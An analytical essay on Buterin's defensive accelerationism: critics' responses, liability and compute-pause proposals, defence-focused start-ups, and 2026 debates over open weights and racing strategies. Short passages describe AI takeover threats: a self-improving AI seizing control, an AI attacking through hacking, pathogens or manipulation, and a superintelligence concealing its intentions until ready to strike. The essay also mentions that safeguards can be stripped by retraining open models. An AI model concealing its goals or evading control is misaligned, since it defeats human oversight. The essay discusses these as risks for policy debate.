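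Self-improving AI would make the balance even less stable. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If one AI starts out 10% more capable than another and both double in capability every year, the leader will still be 10% ahead after a decade. But if each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, starting at 100% a year for the weaker one, the leader will be 1.8 times as capable as the other after 0.8 years and 11 times as capable after 0.9 years. Shortages of chips and electricity would stop a real AI from growing like this for long, but a short burst might be enough for it to take control.

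Buterin thinks people would end up as pets even if the balance held. Mowshowitz finds this prediction oddly optimistic because he sees no reason such a world would keep humans.

Buterin's solution is for people to merge with AI. Developers would begin with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as drawing programs in which the artist and the AI take turns. Later they would connect computers directly to the brain, and eventually people might upload their minds. Mowshowitz asked how a decentralised world could choose this path when competition rewards anyone who removes humans from the process. This objection is hard for Buterin to answer because he makes the same argument against *Star Trek*. He thinks its human captains could not stay in command for long, since ships run entirely by computers would outperform theirs.

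### Praise from both camps

Buterin got feedback from both camps before publishing. He thanks Nate Soares, who wants to stop AI development, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. He also thanks Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm and later a White House adviser on AI. Few texts on AI in 2023 had such a mixed group of early readers, though commenting on a draft doesn't imply agreeing with it.

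Rob Wiblin told Buterin that his essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a Twitter account about the danger of extinction, had ever shared approvingly. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen also recommended it, and Andreessen called it "self-recommending". That phrase usually means that a work is worth reading because of who wrote it, so it gives little indication of which parts Andreessen liked. Mowshowitz suspected that the "acc" in the name and Buterin's reputation were enough to win accelerationists' approval.

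Buterin's tone helped. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, contrasted his empathy with Andreessen's contempt for people who disagree. Buterin also ends his essay by explaining to eight groups, from effective altruists to public health advocates, why d/acc fits what they already believe. He tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is a "subspecies" of their movement.

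Readers understood Buterin's essay in quite different ways. A columnist for the crypto site Unchained placed him closer to e/acc than to effective altruism and was glad he spent little time on "sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI". Mowshowitz praised the essay for its clear statements about existential risk. Mowshowitz was right, since the essay has a section arguing that extinction is a serious danger. The name d/acc was even easier to misread. By 2025 Buterin had come across people who called themselves d/acc but described their focus as "OFFENSE".

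In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin gave a deeper reason for the welcome. He takes the fear that AI will create a totalitarian world government as seriously as the fear that it will kill everyone. Wiblin similarly suspected that arguments about whether AI will go rogue are often really about trust in authority. Wiblin grew up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government and is inclined to trust those in charge, while Buterin was born in Russia, where the police use facial recognition to identify protesters and visit them later.

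Buterin added that this distrust extends beyond American libertarians. Very few people would accept a world dictatorship run by a major government picked at random, even if some might accept one run by their own. A safety plan that avoids a single controller could therefore appeal to many foreign governments as well as to accelerationists.

Wiblin also offered the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it didn't take a side. It agreed with enthusiasts that technology is good and with worriers that AI may be an exception, but didn't say which consideration should decide policy. Buterin replied that policy involves more than choosing how fast to go, and that he could do more good by influencing what people build. This is a fair answer for someone deciding which company to start, and the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had already launched a programme inspired by the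 essay. It is less helpful to a legislator voting on whether companies may train the next model.

### The objection from short timelines

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from safety advocates, who argued that defenders wouldn't finish building better vaccines and safer computers before strong AI arrived, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. They thought the plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but many expected AI that matches people at most tasks within about three years, and superintelligence about three years later.

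When Wiblin interviewed him in 2024, Buterin said he was very unsure about the timing and gave some weight to five, fifty and five hundred years. He added that if people do gain extra time, they will need something to do with it. By January 2025 he had gone further, admitting that the first essay had no specific plan for slowing anything down beyond "vague appeals" and asking which rules he would support if the danger was high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

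The dispute about timing continued in July 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo posted *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which reproduced Buterin's criticism of his forecast. According to a LessWrong writer's summary in *Shanzson AI 2027 timeline*, Kokotajlo agrees that if AI takes longer to arrive, people could build more defences first. So he and Buterin disagree more about whether there is time to build defences than about whether they are worth having.

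### Liability

Buterin's first choice in 2025 was legal liability for harm that AI causes. Unlike SB 1047's threshold for training costs, liability doesn't depend on how developers build models in a particular year. He would put most of the liability on users, because they decide what an AI does, and he expects this to favour tools that follow instructions over machines that pursue their own goals. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold developers and companies that offer AI as a service partly responsible.

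He suggested that a machine's owner should also be liable if an AI hacks into the machine and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give a laboratory a strong reason to secure its DNA synthesiser before anything went wrong.

*AI #99* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that much of this is backwards. Buterin had defended a kind of "tax" on control, which would make developers more liable for systems they control than for systems they have released. Mowshowitz objected that this would reward a company for releasing a dangerous model that no one could then control. He compared the rule about hijacked machines to prosecuting people because their computers had caught a virus. He also imagined that everyone would need insurance, and that insurers would require AIs to monitor every system. If so, the rule would produce some of the surveillance that d/acc is supposed to prevent.

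His more basic objection is that liability doesn't work for the worst outcomes. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and a company that would go bankrupt over a billion dollars in damages has no more reason to fear a trillion. Buterin accepts that liability does little about militaries, which worry him most.

### A pause button for the world's AI chips

If liability wasn't "muscular" enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He proposed keeping this ability in reserve in case an AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked a catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency work can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

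In one version, manufacturers would put a secure chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices such as laptops. Each week, three major international bodies would publish digital signatures, and the hardware would keep running only if it received all three. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so nobody could switch off a competitor's data centre while leaving their own running.

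This design partly answers the objection that Buterin's proposal gives a few people the power he warned about. The three bodies could stop AI but couldn't use it to rule anyone. They would also struggle to exempt an army, which a legislature can do with a single clause. Buterin prefers this design to American export controls, which restrict one side and require trust in the other.

But requiring all three signatures means any one body could halt nearly all the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so to get something else it wanted. If only two signatures were necessary, no single body could do this, but two could keep the machines running over the third's objections. Buterin's version makes a shutdown easier, which makes much more sense if the main danger is a runaway AI than if it is political blackmail.

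The button would also take time to install. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, every new chip carried the lock, and old chips stayed in use, unlocked hardware would fall to a tenth of the total after about three years and four months, and to a hundredth after more than six and a half years. If superintelligence arrived in five years, the button might be able to cut available computing power by 90% by then, but not by 99% unless owners replaced their old machines early. All the major chip-making countries would have to agree first, including China.

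Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary. He expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and laptops wouldn't carry the lock. The pause would give people time to strengthen computers against hacking, buildings against engineered diseases and public debate against manipulation. He expects an AI to attempt a takeover in those ways, though a superintelligence might well find another.

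### Whether the praise survived

Mowshowitz, a prominent safety advocate, liked d/acc and hoped people would try nearly all of it, but he didn't think it could solve the central problem. He answered that liability is clearly too weak, which by Buterin's own reasoning means that the world needs the button. Even after this proposal, the most drastic that d/acc had produced, he still wanted more coercion, and he thought Buterin was too averse to central authority of any kind.

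Wiblin had predicted in 2024 that people who fear central power would be very hostile to any plan for controlling computing power. Buterin's pause button should have been a good test of this, because those people admired him. But leading accelerationists such as Andreessen and Verdon do not seem to have answered it publicly at the time. The crypto news site Coinlive reported one blunt reply, from a user who strongly opposed d/acc and called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. The user might not have been an accelerationist, since a safety advocate could make the same complaint.

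Andreessen would probably oppose giving three international bodies a weekly veto. His manifesto treats delaying AI as a form of killing, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* reads it as leaving decisions about technology to markets alone. The industry's reaction to a milder measure suggests that it would object too. In the same month, the Biden administration planned to cap most countries at about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, with exceptions for approved companies. Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, attacked the plan fiercely. Companies didn't have to spend money fighting Buterin's button because it was only an idea in an essay.

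Andreessen's firm, a16z, stayed friendly with Buterin. In March 2026 its crypto podcast hosted *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a debate between him and Verdon, and in May the firm posted *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). But a16z is a large investor in cryptocurrency and would want good relations with the creator of Ethereum whatever he thought about AI, and nothing suggests that its goodwill extended to the pause. Andreessen's praise in 2023 was therefore grade 2, friendly and requiring no sacrifice from him.

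Buterin changed his position more than any of his admirers did. A safety argument persuaded him that speeding up defence might not be enough, and he responded with a plan that many of his libertarian readers were bound to dislike. That is closer to convergence than anything Andreessen did, though Buterin had never shared Andreessen's confidence about AI and so had less to change his mind about.

Accelerationists could have compromised with Buterin. He argued that the button would do developers little harm until somebody pressed it, and anyone who is sure AI is safe should expect that nobody will need to. They would probably reply that officials would press it for bad reasons. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came without agreed tests or thresholds, makes that worry harder to dismiss.

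## Companies and funds built on defensive acceleration

Buterin's pause button needed governments to agree, but anyone with money could act on the rest of d/acc. Matt Clifford did so within six months. He had co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), a London incubator that pays talented people to find a business partner and start a company. In 2023 he took leave to help lead the negotiations for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and when he returned, he asked himself what he could do in the private sector about AI's dangers.

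### The 2024 programme

In May 2024, Clifford invited applications for a small London cohort that he would run himself (*Introducing def/acc at EF*, 2024). He wrote that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it ("blunt the spear") or by building better defences ("strengthen the shield"). He chose to build defences, and called defensive technology "close to a free lunch" whatever one believes about regulation.

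EF paid members' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, it got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Half bought 8% of the shares, which values a new company at about $1.6 million. The other half would turn into shares later, on terms as good as those of other early investors. EF then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money. Microsoft offered the cohort's start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

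Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, agreed to get involved. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman joined Clifford for the launch event. 80,000 Hours advertised the programme to its audience, and EF extended the deadline for people inspired by the Buterin interview. Clifford's post appeals to accelerationists too, since it traces almost everything people value to scientific and technological progress. But the advisers he named did not include e/acc's founders or anyone from a16z.

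EF appears to have run the programme only once. Microsoft's announcement invited people to register for future cohorts, but Clifford mentions only the 2024 programme on his website. He now leads international affairs at Anthropic and remains EF's non-executive chair.

EF's interest in AI safety continued on a smaller scale. In 2025 two of its interns organised a 12-hour event at which about 30 people built prototypes that had to improve AI security and have the potential to become large businesses. In *Hacking away at p doom*, Prince and Josh recall that they didn't ask permission and that EF wasn't going to "lavish a bunch of money on us". BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, paid for most of the event, and Clifford gave up a Saturday morning to speak at it.

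### What the companies build

Several companies on the 2025 demo day list from Entrepreneurs First (EF) fit the theme of defensive acceleration. HelmGuard and Parakeet Security work on cybersecurity, ChronosDx is developing a chip that detects disease, and Mutable Tactics writes software for military drones. The list also includes a maker of video advertisements and a company that builds AI companions for children. Neither the list nor EF's company pages show which start-ups came from the def/acc cohort, so the programme's record is hard to judge.

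HelmGuard shows how a defensive company can change as it grows. In 2025 it advertised a "cybersecurity superintelligence platform" and had trials at financial firms. By September 2026 it was selling software that uses AI agents to check whether banks, insurers and hospitals meet their risk and compliance rules, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026). The software may well prevent some break-ins, and the questionnaires it replaces probably prevented very few, but this is a much narrower aim than protecting civilisation against powerful AI.

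Asymmetric Security stays closer to the original idea. It started in 2025, too late for the 2024 cohort, but EF backs it. Its co-founder Alexis Carlier also co-founded GovAI, an AI policy institute, and ran AI security programmes at RAND. The company uses AI to investigate cyberattacks, beginning with email fraud against businesses, and promises to charge half what other firms do for those investigations. Carlier wants to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders" and considers the theft of AI models one of the most serious security risks, as Arghire reports in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*.

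HelmGuard, Asymmetric and Mutable Tactics announced funding rounds totaling $13.6 million. That is a substantial amount for young companies, but Andreessen and Horowitz gave nearly four times as much to one network of super PACs.

### Who owns them

The funding announcements of 2025 and 2026 show little sign that accelerationist investors and AI safety funders have bought shares in the same defensive company. Shared ownership would give them a lasting financial reason to cooperate.

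| Company | What it does | Backers include | Ties to either camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelmGuard | Compliance and security checks | Infinity Ventures, Frontline, FinTech Collective, Stage 2 Capital, EF | None apparent |
| Mutable Tactics | Software for teams of drones | Seraphim Space, the UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), Koro, Transpose, EF | None apparent |
| Asymmetric Security | Investigation of cyberattacks | Susa Ventures, Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures, EF | AI safety, through Halcyon |
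| Refute | Detection of disinformation | Amadeus Capital Partners, NSSIF, Playfair, Episode 1, Osney Capital | None apparent |
| Hacktron | Detection of software flaws | Crane Venture Partners, Project Europe, Vercel Ventures, Plug and Play Ventures, Cambridge Enterprise Ventures | None apparent |
| EF itself | Start-ups of every kind | Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman, Reid Hoffman, Demis Hassabis | Both, loosely |

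Among the start-ups, Asymmetric is the best example of the two camps coming together. One of its backers, Halcyon Ventures, is linked to Halcyon Futures, which supports people preparing the world for transformative AI. But Susa, which led the round, is an ordinary venture firm with commercial reasons for investing. Its co-founder Chad Byers called Asymmetric's services business "compelling in its own right" and a way into the wider corporate security market (Startup Mag, 2026).

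EF has a more mixed set of owners. Its investors include Friedman and Patrick Collison, who also invested in Mechanize, and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But def/acc was one small programme at the $1.3 billion incubator, and nothing suggests that any of them invested because of it.

The British state invests in these companies more often than either camp does. NSSIF, a government fund, backed both Mutable Tactics and Refute. In June 2026 it also celebrated the closing of a £60 million fund for young cybersecurity companies (NSSIF, 2026), run by Osney Capital, which had also invested in Refute. Governments and companies were buying protection against hackers long before anyone called it d/acc, and most of these investments would probably have happened without Buterin's essay.

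The people who still use the label seem to come mainly from the safety side. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), paid for by Halcyon Futures, drew more than 70 people in London in November and over 1,000 worldwide. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) drew 157 people in San Francisco and was sponsored by Halcyon Futures and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Buterin had wanted to give enthusiasts something useful to build, and by 2025 safety organisations were doing much of the recruiting.

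### Balvi and the things nobody buys

Many of the defences Buterin most wants have no obvious customer. He told 80,000 Hours that a lot of protection against disease would need no coercion and "maybe at most $5 billion of government money", but that it wasn't happening. In excerpts published as *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he complained that vaccine programmes had stalled after COVID and that everyone agreed in theory on cleaning indoor air but hardly anyone did it.

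He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop without lockdowns. Filters and ventilation already clean much of the indoor air, and pocket testers can detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester finds it nearby and stay home if they test positive. Suppose, for illustration, that filtered air has already cut the number of people each patient infects to two. If 60% of people take precautions that fully prevent them from infecting others, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If only 40% do, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. A company that sold air testers only to the 40% of people who can most easily afford them could therefore make a good profit while the pandemic continued.

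Balvi, Buterin's fund for this kind of work, gives grants and doesn't need a return, so it can pay for projects that venture investors would skip. The money was Buterin's own, so the fund is evidence of his commitment but doesn't show that the two camps are pooling money.

Buterin's preference for open-source technology makes the funding problem worse, because a firm that gives away its designs loses one of the usual ways to make money. Buterin says several organisations that Balvi funds have nonetheless built successful open-source businesses, but he concedes that the leading projects in vaccines and most other d/acc fields are still proprietary.

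Prince and Josh make the best case for relying on companies anyway. They define impact as "magnitude * direction", and argue that AI safety people worry so much about direction that they neglect magnitude. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a successful start-up can raise far more capital and hire many of the people whom existing safety organisations can't absorb. But a large company that drifts toward whatever its customers will pay for may contribute less to safety than a small charity that doesn't drift, and if the company drifts far enough to do harm, its size makes the harm greater. The two interns admit that keeping a company headed in the right direction is "tough".

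### The d/acc day at Devcon

In November 2024, Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers, devoted a full day to Buterin's d/acc movement. Buterin introduced the theme in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), and other speakers covered biological defence, secure cryptography, ways for the public to work out what is true, brain technology and physical resilience.

Buterin was delighted that people from such different fields took an interest in one another's work, and he considered the day proof that d/acc could build a broad coalition.

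The d/acc event brought together people from different specialisms more than it brought together the two AI camps. In *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024), Buterin appeared with two economists, neither of them a likely spokesman for the safety camp. Robin Hanson has argued for years against the sudden AI takeover that Yudkowsky predicts, and Eli Dourado writes about how to speed up economic growth. The programme also included "decentralized AI", and Buterin wrote two months later that enthusiasts of that field often pay too little attention to defence. The event introduced people to each other's projects, but it doesn't seem to have led accelerationists and safety advocates to fund anything together.

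### Telling defence from offence

A tool that finds flaws in software is much harder to classify as defensive than an air filter, which is very hard to use as a weapon. Hacktron, a start-up founded by competitive hackers, tests programs continuously and has already found serious flaws in widely used ones, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *AI-powered Cybersecurity*. Its customers can use the results to repair their software, but a criminal could use them to break in.

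Other companies go further and imitate the attacker. Armadin is building an AI that attacks its customers' systems to find weaknesses before real intruders do, and Menlo Ventures, an investor, lists one of Armadin's founders as "Chief Offensive Security Officer". Irregular, which Sequoia Capital describes as a defensive security lab, runs hacking tests on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These businesses are defensive because the owner of the system has agreed to the attack, though the same technology would work without permission.

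Whether attackers or defenders gain from a better tool for finding software flaws depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly patches spread. Suppose a million computers run a program with a dangerous flaw. Defenders find it, and the developer takes ten days to write a patch. After that, half of the remaining unpatched computers install it every week or, in a slower case, every 30 days. The table shows how many computers are still vulnerable when attackers find the same flaw.

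| Defenders' head start | Half update each week | Half update every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 days | 138,000 | 630,000 |
| 60 days | 7,000 | 315,000 |

The head start helps much more when people update quickly. Extending it from 30 to 60 days cuts the number of exposed computers by about 95% in the fast column but only by half in the slow one. If defenders get no head start, every machine is vulnerable when the attack begins, but fast updating still shortens it. The calculations leave out machines that never update, such as old hospital and factory equipment. They also ignore that attackers can learn of a flaw when its patch is published.

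Defenders have one lasting advantage, since developers can search new software for flaws before releasing it. If they find and fix a flaw then, attackers never get to use it. Tools that make flaws easier to find might therefore favour defenders in the long run while making the next few years dangerous, because so much unexamined software is already in use.

This example shows a conflict within d/acc. Buterin wants technology that protects people without giving more power to a central authority. But for defenders to get a head start, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender and keep the tool from everyone else for a while. Releasing the tool openly avoids the need for a gatekeeper but eliminates the head start. Anthropic's Mythos raised this difficulty. Faster patching doesn't require a gatekeeper, so accelerationists and safety advocates should find it the easiest part of cyber defence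 to support together.

Disinformation raises a different problem, because people disagree about who the attacker is. Refute, the subject of NSSIF's *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities*, says it protects companies and democracies from campaigns that mix automated accounts with human influencers. Exposing a network of fake accounts is fairly neutral, but an accelerationist who distrusts state censorship would have reason to worry that a government security fund owns part of a company that identifies disinformation. Buterin prefers Community Notes because no official decides which posts are false.

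### Ordinary weapons

When EF's programme was new, Leong warned in *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* that it might produce companies that did nothing to reduce extinction risk, such as makers of autonomous weapons or medical diagnostic software. EF's demo day list the following year included a drone company and a diagnostics company, though they may not have come through def/acc.

Of the two, the drone company, Mutable Tactics, is harder to call defensive. It beat 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian competition to counter drones, which is defence by almost any definition. But in March 2026 it raised $2.1 million for software that lets air, land and sea drones keep operating and making decisions when they lose contact with their operators, as Martin (2026) reports in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate*. An invading army would find this software useful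 too. The software is also a step closer to the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to supply, although coordinating drones is different from letting them choose whom to kill.

Clifford would probably be comfortable with this, since he counts missile defence as def/acc. He can also point to Ukraine, which by Buterin's account destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet cheaply and without a navy. Buterin is warier, and warned that someone might start making weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that "something completely different is happening in Gaza". He doesn't think anyone can pick a side and rely on it to stay good.

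Buterin's test is whether a tool is naturally better at protecting than at destroying. Air filters and vaccines pass easily, and secure software usually does. Drone software mostly fails, because its effect depends on who uses it. If investors applied this test strictly, the "defensive acceleration" label would mean more, but it would cover fewer of the companies that customers are eager to pay. They would also need to repeat the test as weapons improve. The Mohists' city walls, for example, saved lives in ancient China until better siege weapons overcame them.

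### Defence without restraint

An accelerationist can support every company in this field without agreeing to slow anything down. Clifford's free lunch was meant to appeal for that reason. Safety advocates may reasonably ask what they have gained if the same investor funds both defensive technology and more dangerous AI.

One reply is that accepting d/acc at all means conceding that the order in which technologies are developed matters. Rob Wiblin told Buterin that nearly everyone in the debate wants the same technologies eventually, and that they disagree about whether "we need A to make B safe". But funding A doesn't stop anyone from building B at the same time, and most safety advocates want B to wait.

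Buterin offered a reason why accelerationists might want defensive technology as an alternative to pausing superintelligence. He argued that enforcing a pause would take something close to a world government, which other people would then try to use against technologies they disliked, such as genetic enhancement of human intelligence. Anyone who fears this can see good defences as a substitute for restraint, while a safety advocate who expects superintelligence within a few years would see them as at best a supplement to it. The two could invest in the same vaccine company while each hoped it would help defeat the other's policy.

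An investor would show real restraint by, for example, passing up a profitable AI company because the defences against its product weren't ready. None of the backers here is known to have done that. Friedman and Patrick Collison hold stakes in both EF and Mechanize, so backing an incubator with a defensive programme evidently didn't require them to hold back elsewhere.

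## Buterin's 2026 arguments with Guillaume Verdon and Scott Alexander

Investors could back defensive start-ups without deciding who should control the most powerful AI. Buterin argued about that question twice in 2026, with Guillaume Verdon in March and with the blogger Scott Alexander in November. All three worry that too few people will control AI, though Alexander worries even more that humans will lose control of it altogether.

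### The debate with Verdon

*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* ran for 98 minutes on a16z's crypto podcast. The hosts were Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of the firm's crypto arm, and Shaw Walters, who founded the AI company Eliza Labs. Two weeks later a16z repeated the episode on its main show as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Lazzarin has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", so the venue wasn't neutral.

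Buterin and Verdon both want ordinary users to be able to run AI on machines they own. When someone uses a model over the internet, the company hosting it can read the conversation, change the model or close the account, and a government can order the company to do any of these. A company can't do any of this to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Open hardware extends the idea to chips by letting outsiders check a public design for a back door or hidden off switch. Verdon also has a business reason to care about hardware, since his company, Extropic, designs AI chips.

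Buterin and Verdon disagree about Buterin's pause button, a lock that would let international bodies halt industrial AI chips. It would clearly violate the constitutional right to computing power that Verdon wants. Buterin would exempt laptops and other consumer devices, which addresses most of what the two men say about ordinary users. But someone who needs a warehouse of chips to compete with OpenAI would be protected only under Verdon's rule. Open designs could at least make the lock easier to trust, because owners could confirm that it did nothing but halt the chips.

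The podcast's summary of the dispute was "Can acceleration be steered, or is that beyond our control?" In Verdon's theory, technological growth is part of a physical tendency that planners understand too poorly to direct. Buterin thinks people have directed technological growth before, as with the ozone layer and solar panels.

Both positions have weaknesses. Verdon must think some steering is possible, because a constitutional right to computing power would be a whole society's deliberate choice about who gets a technology. The trouble with Buterin's ozone example is that manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals they gave up. Nothing obvious can replace an AI that does any job, which is why the founders of Mechanize expect nobody to go without it. Solar power is a better precedent for d/acc, because governments made it cheaper without first needing everyone to give up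 fossil fuels.

Verdon opposes slowing AI down because whoever had the power to impose a delay would be the kind of central authority he fears. Buterin would rather build defences than slow AI down, but he wants a way to pause it in an emergency.

The podcast spent about eight minutes on slowing AI, less than half the time it spent on open source, open hardware and locally run models. Another 15 minutes or so went to crypto as a "trust layer" between humans and AI, a subject on which the creator of Ethereum and a crypto investor were likely to agree.

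### Whether a gentler opponent got further

In early 2024, Verdon had debated a very different opponent, Connor Leahy, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy runs the AI safety company Conjecture and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. He pressed Verdon with extreme cases, asking, for example, whether society should ban any technology at all and whether it would be all right to publish the blueprints of an F-16 fighter.

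This method can get somebody to admit that a line exists somewhere, but that matters little unless it affects where they would draw the line for AI. Buterin's approach should produce more agreement because it starts from shared ground, but the agreement may be about things the two sides never disputed. For example, hardly anyone in AI safety objects to a person running a small model on a laptop.

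Neither opponent seems to have won a concession, if that means support for an actual restriction on AI. In July 2026, four months after debating Buterin, Verdon still wanted no regulation for now, though he had come to accept a little centralisation. Buterin may have softened his position, but there is no good way to tell, because Anthropic's models had just set off a fight with the government and Verdon explained his views mostly in terms of that fight.

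### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Alexander discussed it the following month in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He accepts the signatories' best argument, that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the user downloads the weights, and that everyone else is borrowing one on a company's terms. If AI becomes as important as he expects, he writes, this could decide whether people are "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs".

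Verdon could have written that phrase, and Buterin would agree with it. The signatories' reasons were probably more mixed. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and signing the letter didn't oblige it to release them.

Anthropic was the most notable absentee. It said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year. Read strictly, the statement would then mean that Anthropic supports only the weaker open models.

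The case for caution is that anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The objection is that caution requires someone to decide what counts as dangerous, and a company that sells closed models has a commercial interest in that decision. TMTPost's *To Anthropic*, a Chinese commentary from late July, compares Anthropic to a water utility that won't show anyone its pipes or accept outside inspection, in case a poisoner learns the layout. The comparison leaves out how much harder it is to poison a reservoir than to download a file. But the commentary is right that it is also risky for one supplier to set the safety standards, judge the risks and decide who gets access, especially for people in a country where that supplier doesn't want to do business.

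Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist", which is awkward for accelerationists who support them. Free models can reduce the revenue a lab uses to pay for its next model. Suppose a new model earns its developer $1 billion a month above running costs until a free equivalent appears. If that takes two years, the developer collects $24 billion. If it takes six months, the developer collects $6 billion. Free models may still speed up AI's spread through the economy, and thousands of outsiders may improve them. But an accelerationist who wants the frontier to move as fast as possible has some reason to prefer closed models, and one who supports open weights anyway presumably also cares about who holds the power.

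Some supporters of the letter suspected that the safety camp was secretly leading the opposition. Alexander thought this suspicion was reasonable but wrong. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had quietly stayed neutral, and that he was neutral too. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait for this to become clear than try to ban open weights now.

His main reason is that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If a dangerous ability appears, the closed labs will have about that long to give warning and prepare. He also thinks the public reacts strongly to disasters but hates preparing for them. Superintelligence still requires preparation, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Criminals with open models, by contrast, would probably cause a smaller disaster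 first. Governments would then act without help from AI safety advocates, who can save their influence for other causes.

Part of this depends on a guess about how large the first disaster will be. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that AI will double their effectiveness before increasing it a thousandfold. He accepts that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points to serve as a warning.

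Alexander's forecast is also bleaker about concentrated power than his tone suggests. If a disaster leads governments to ban open weights, the public will be left with closed models under emergency rules, and the yeomen will have become serfs. He says there are other ways to stay free, but that they are "fewer and harder". He still thinks the supporters of open weights deserve the chance to prove him wrong, which is generous, though he gives up little by saying so because he expects to lose any fight over a ban.

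### What Alexander means by SURA and Plan C

Around the start of November, Alexander published *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a strategy he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which makes three demands of anyone who is "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that keeping AI under control is a serious problem:

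1. A company should stop developing stronger AI even if its competitors carry on.
2. An employee should quit, even from a safety job and even if the employer is better than its rivals.
3. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, keep racing.

Alexander agrees that the best outcome is for governments to negotiate a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C applies if they don't. In the version that caused the argument, safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of less careful ones as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the safety-minded companies agree to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before a careless competitor catches up.

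Alexander argues that Plan A probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes for humanity depend on Plan C. He thinks telling careful companies and employees to leave the race would sacrifice Plan C to make Plan A somewhat more likely, and he doubts it would even do that. He wants people to campaign for a global pause while keeping Plan C viable.

The disagreement depends on how likely a race led by a careful company is to end well, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and a good outcome has a 90% chance with a pause, 60% if a careful company leads an unrestrained race, and 40% if a careless one does. If SURA took every careful company out of the race, it would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 46% to break even. But if the chance of a good outcome from a race is only 10% with a careful leader and 5% with a careless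 one, SURA would need to raise the chance of a pause only to about 15%. People who expect alignment to fail under pressure therefore have much less to lose by walking out than people who think a careful company could manage it.

The other question is whether racing gains time. Suppose the leading company is two years from dangerous AI at its present speed, and a careless rival is six months behind.

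| Who speeds up | Leader arrives after | Rival arrives after | Longest possible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Leader by 20% | 20 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| Leader by 20%, rival by 10% | 20 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| Both by 20% | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |

If the rival doesn't react, Plan C gives researchers four more months with the dangerous system, which Bostrom expects to be the most productive time for safety work. If the rival speeds up just as much, the pause is shorter than it would have been without the race, and dangerous AI is out in the world five months earlier. Rivals do usually react, because a breakthrough at one lab shows the others what is possible and attracts investors. The leader also loses part of its advantage if a rival steals its model or trains on its outputs.

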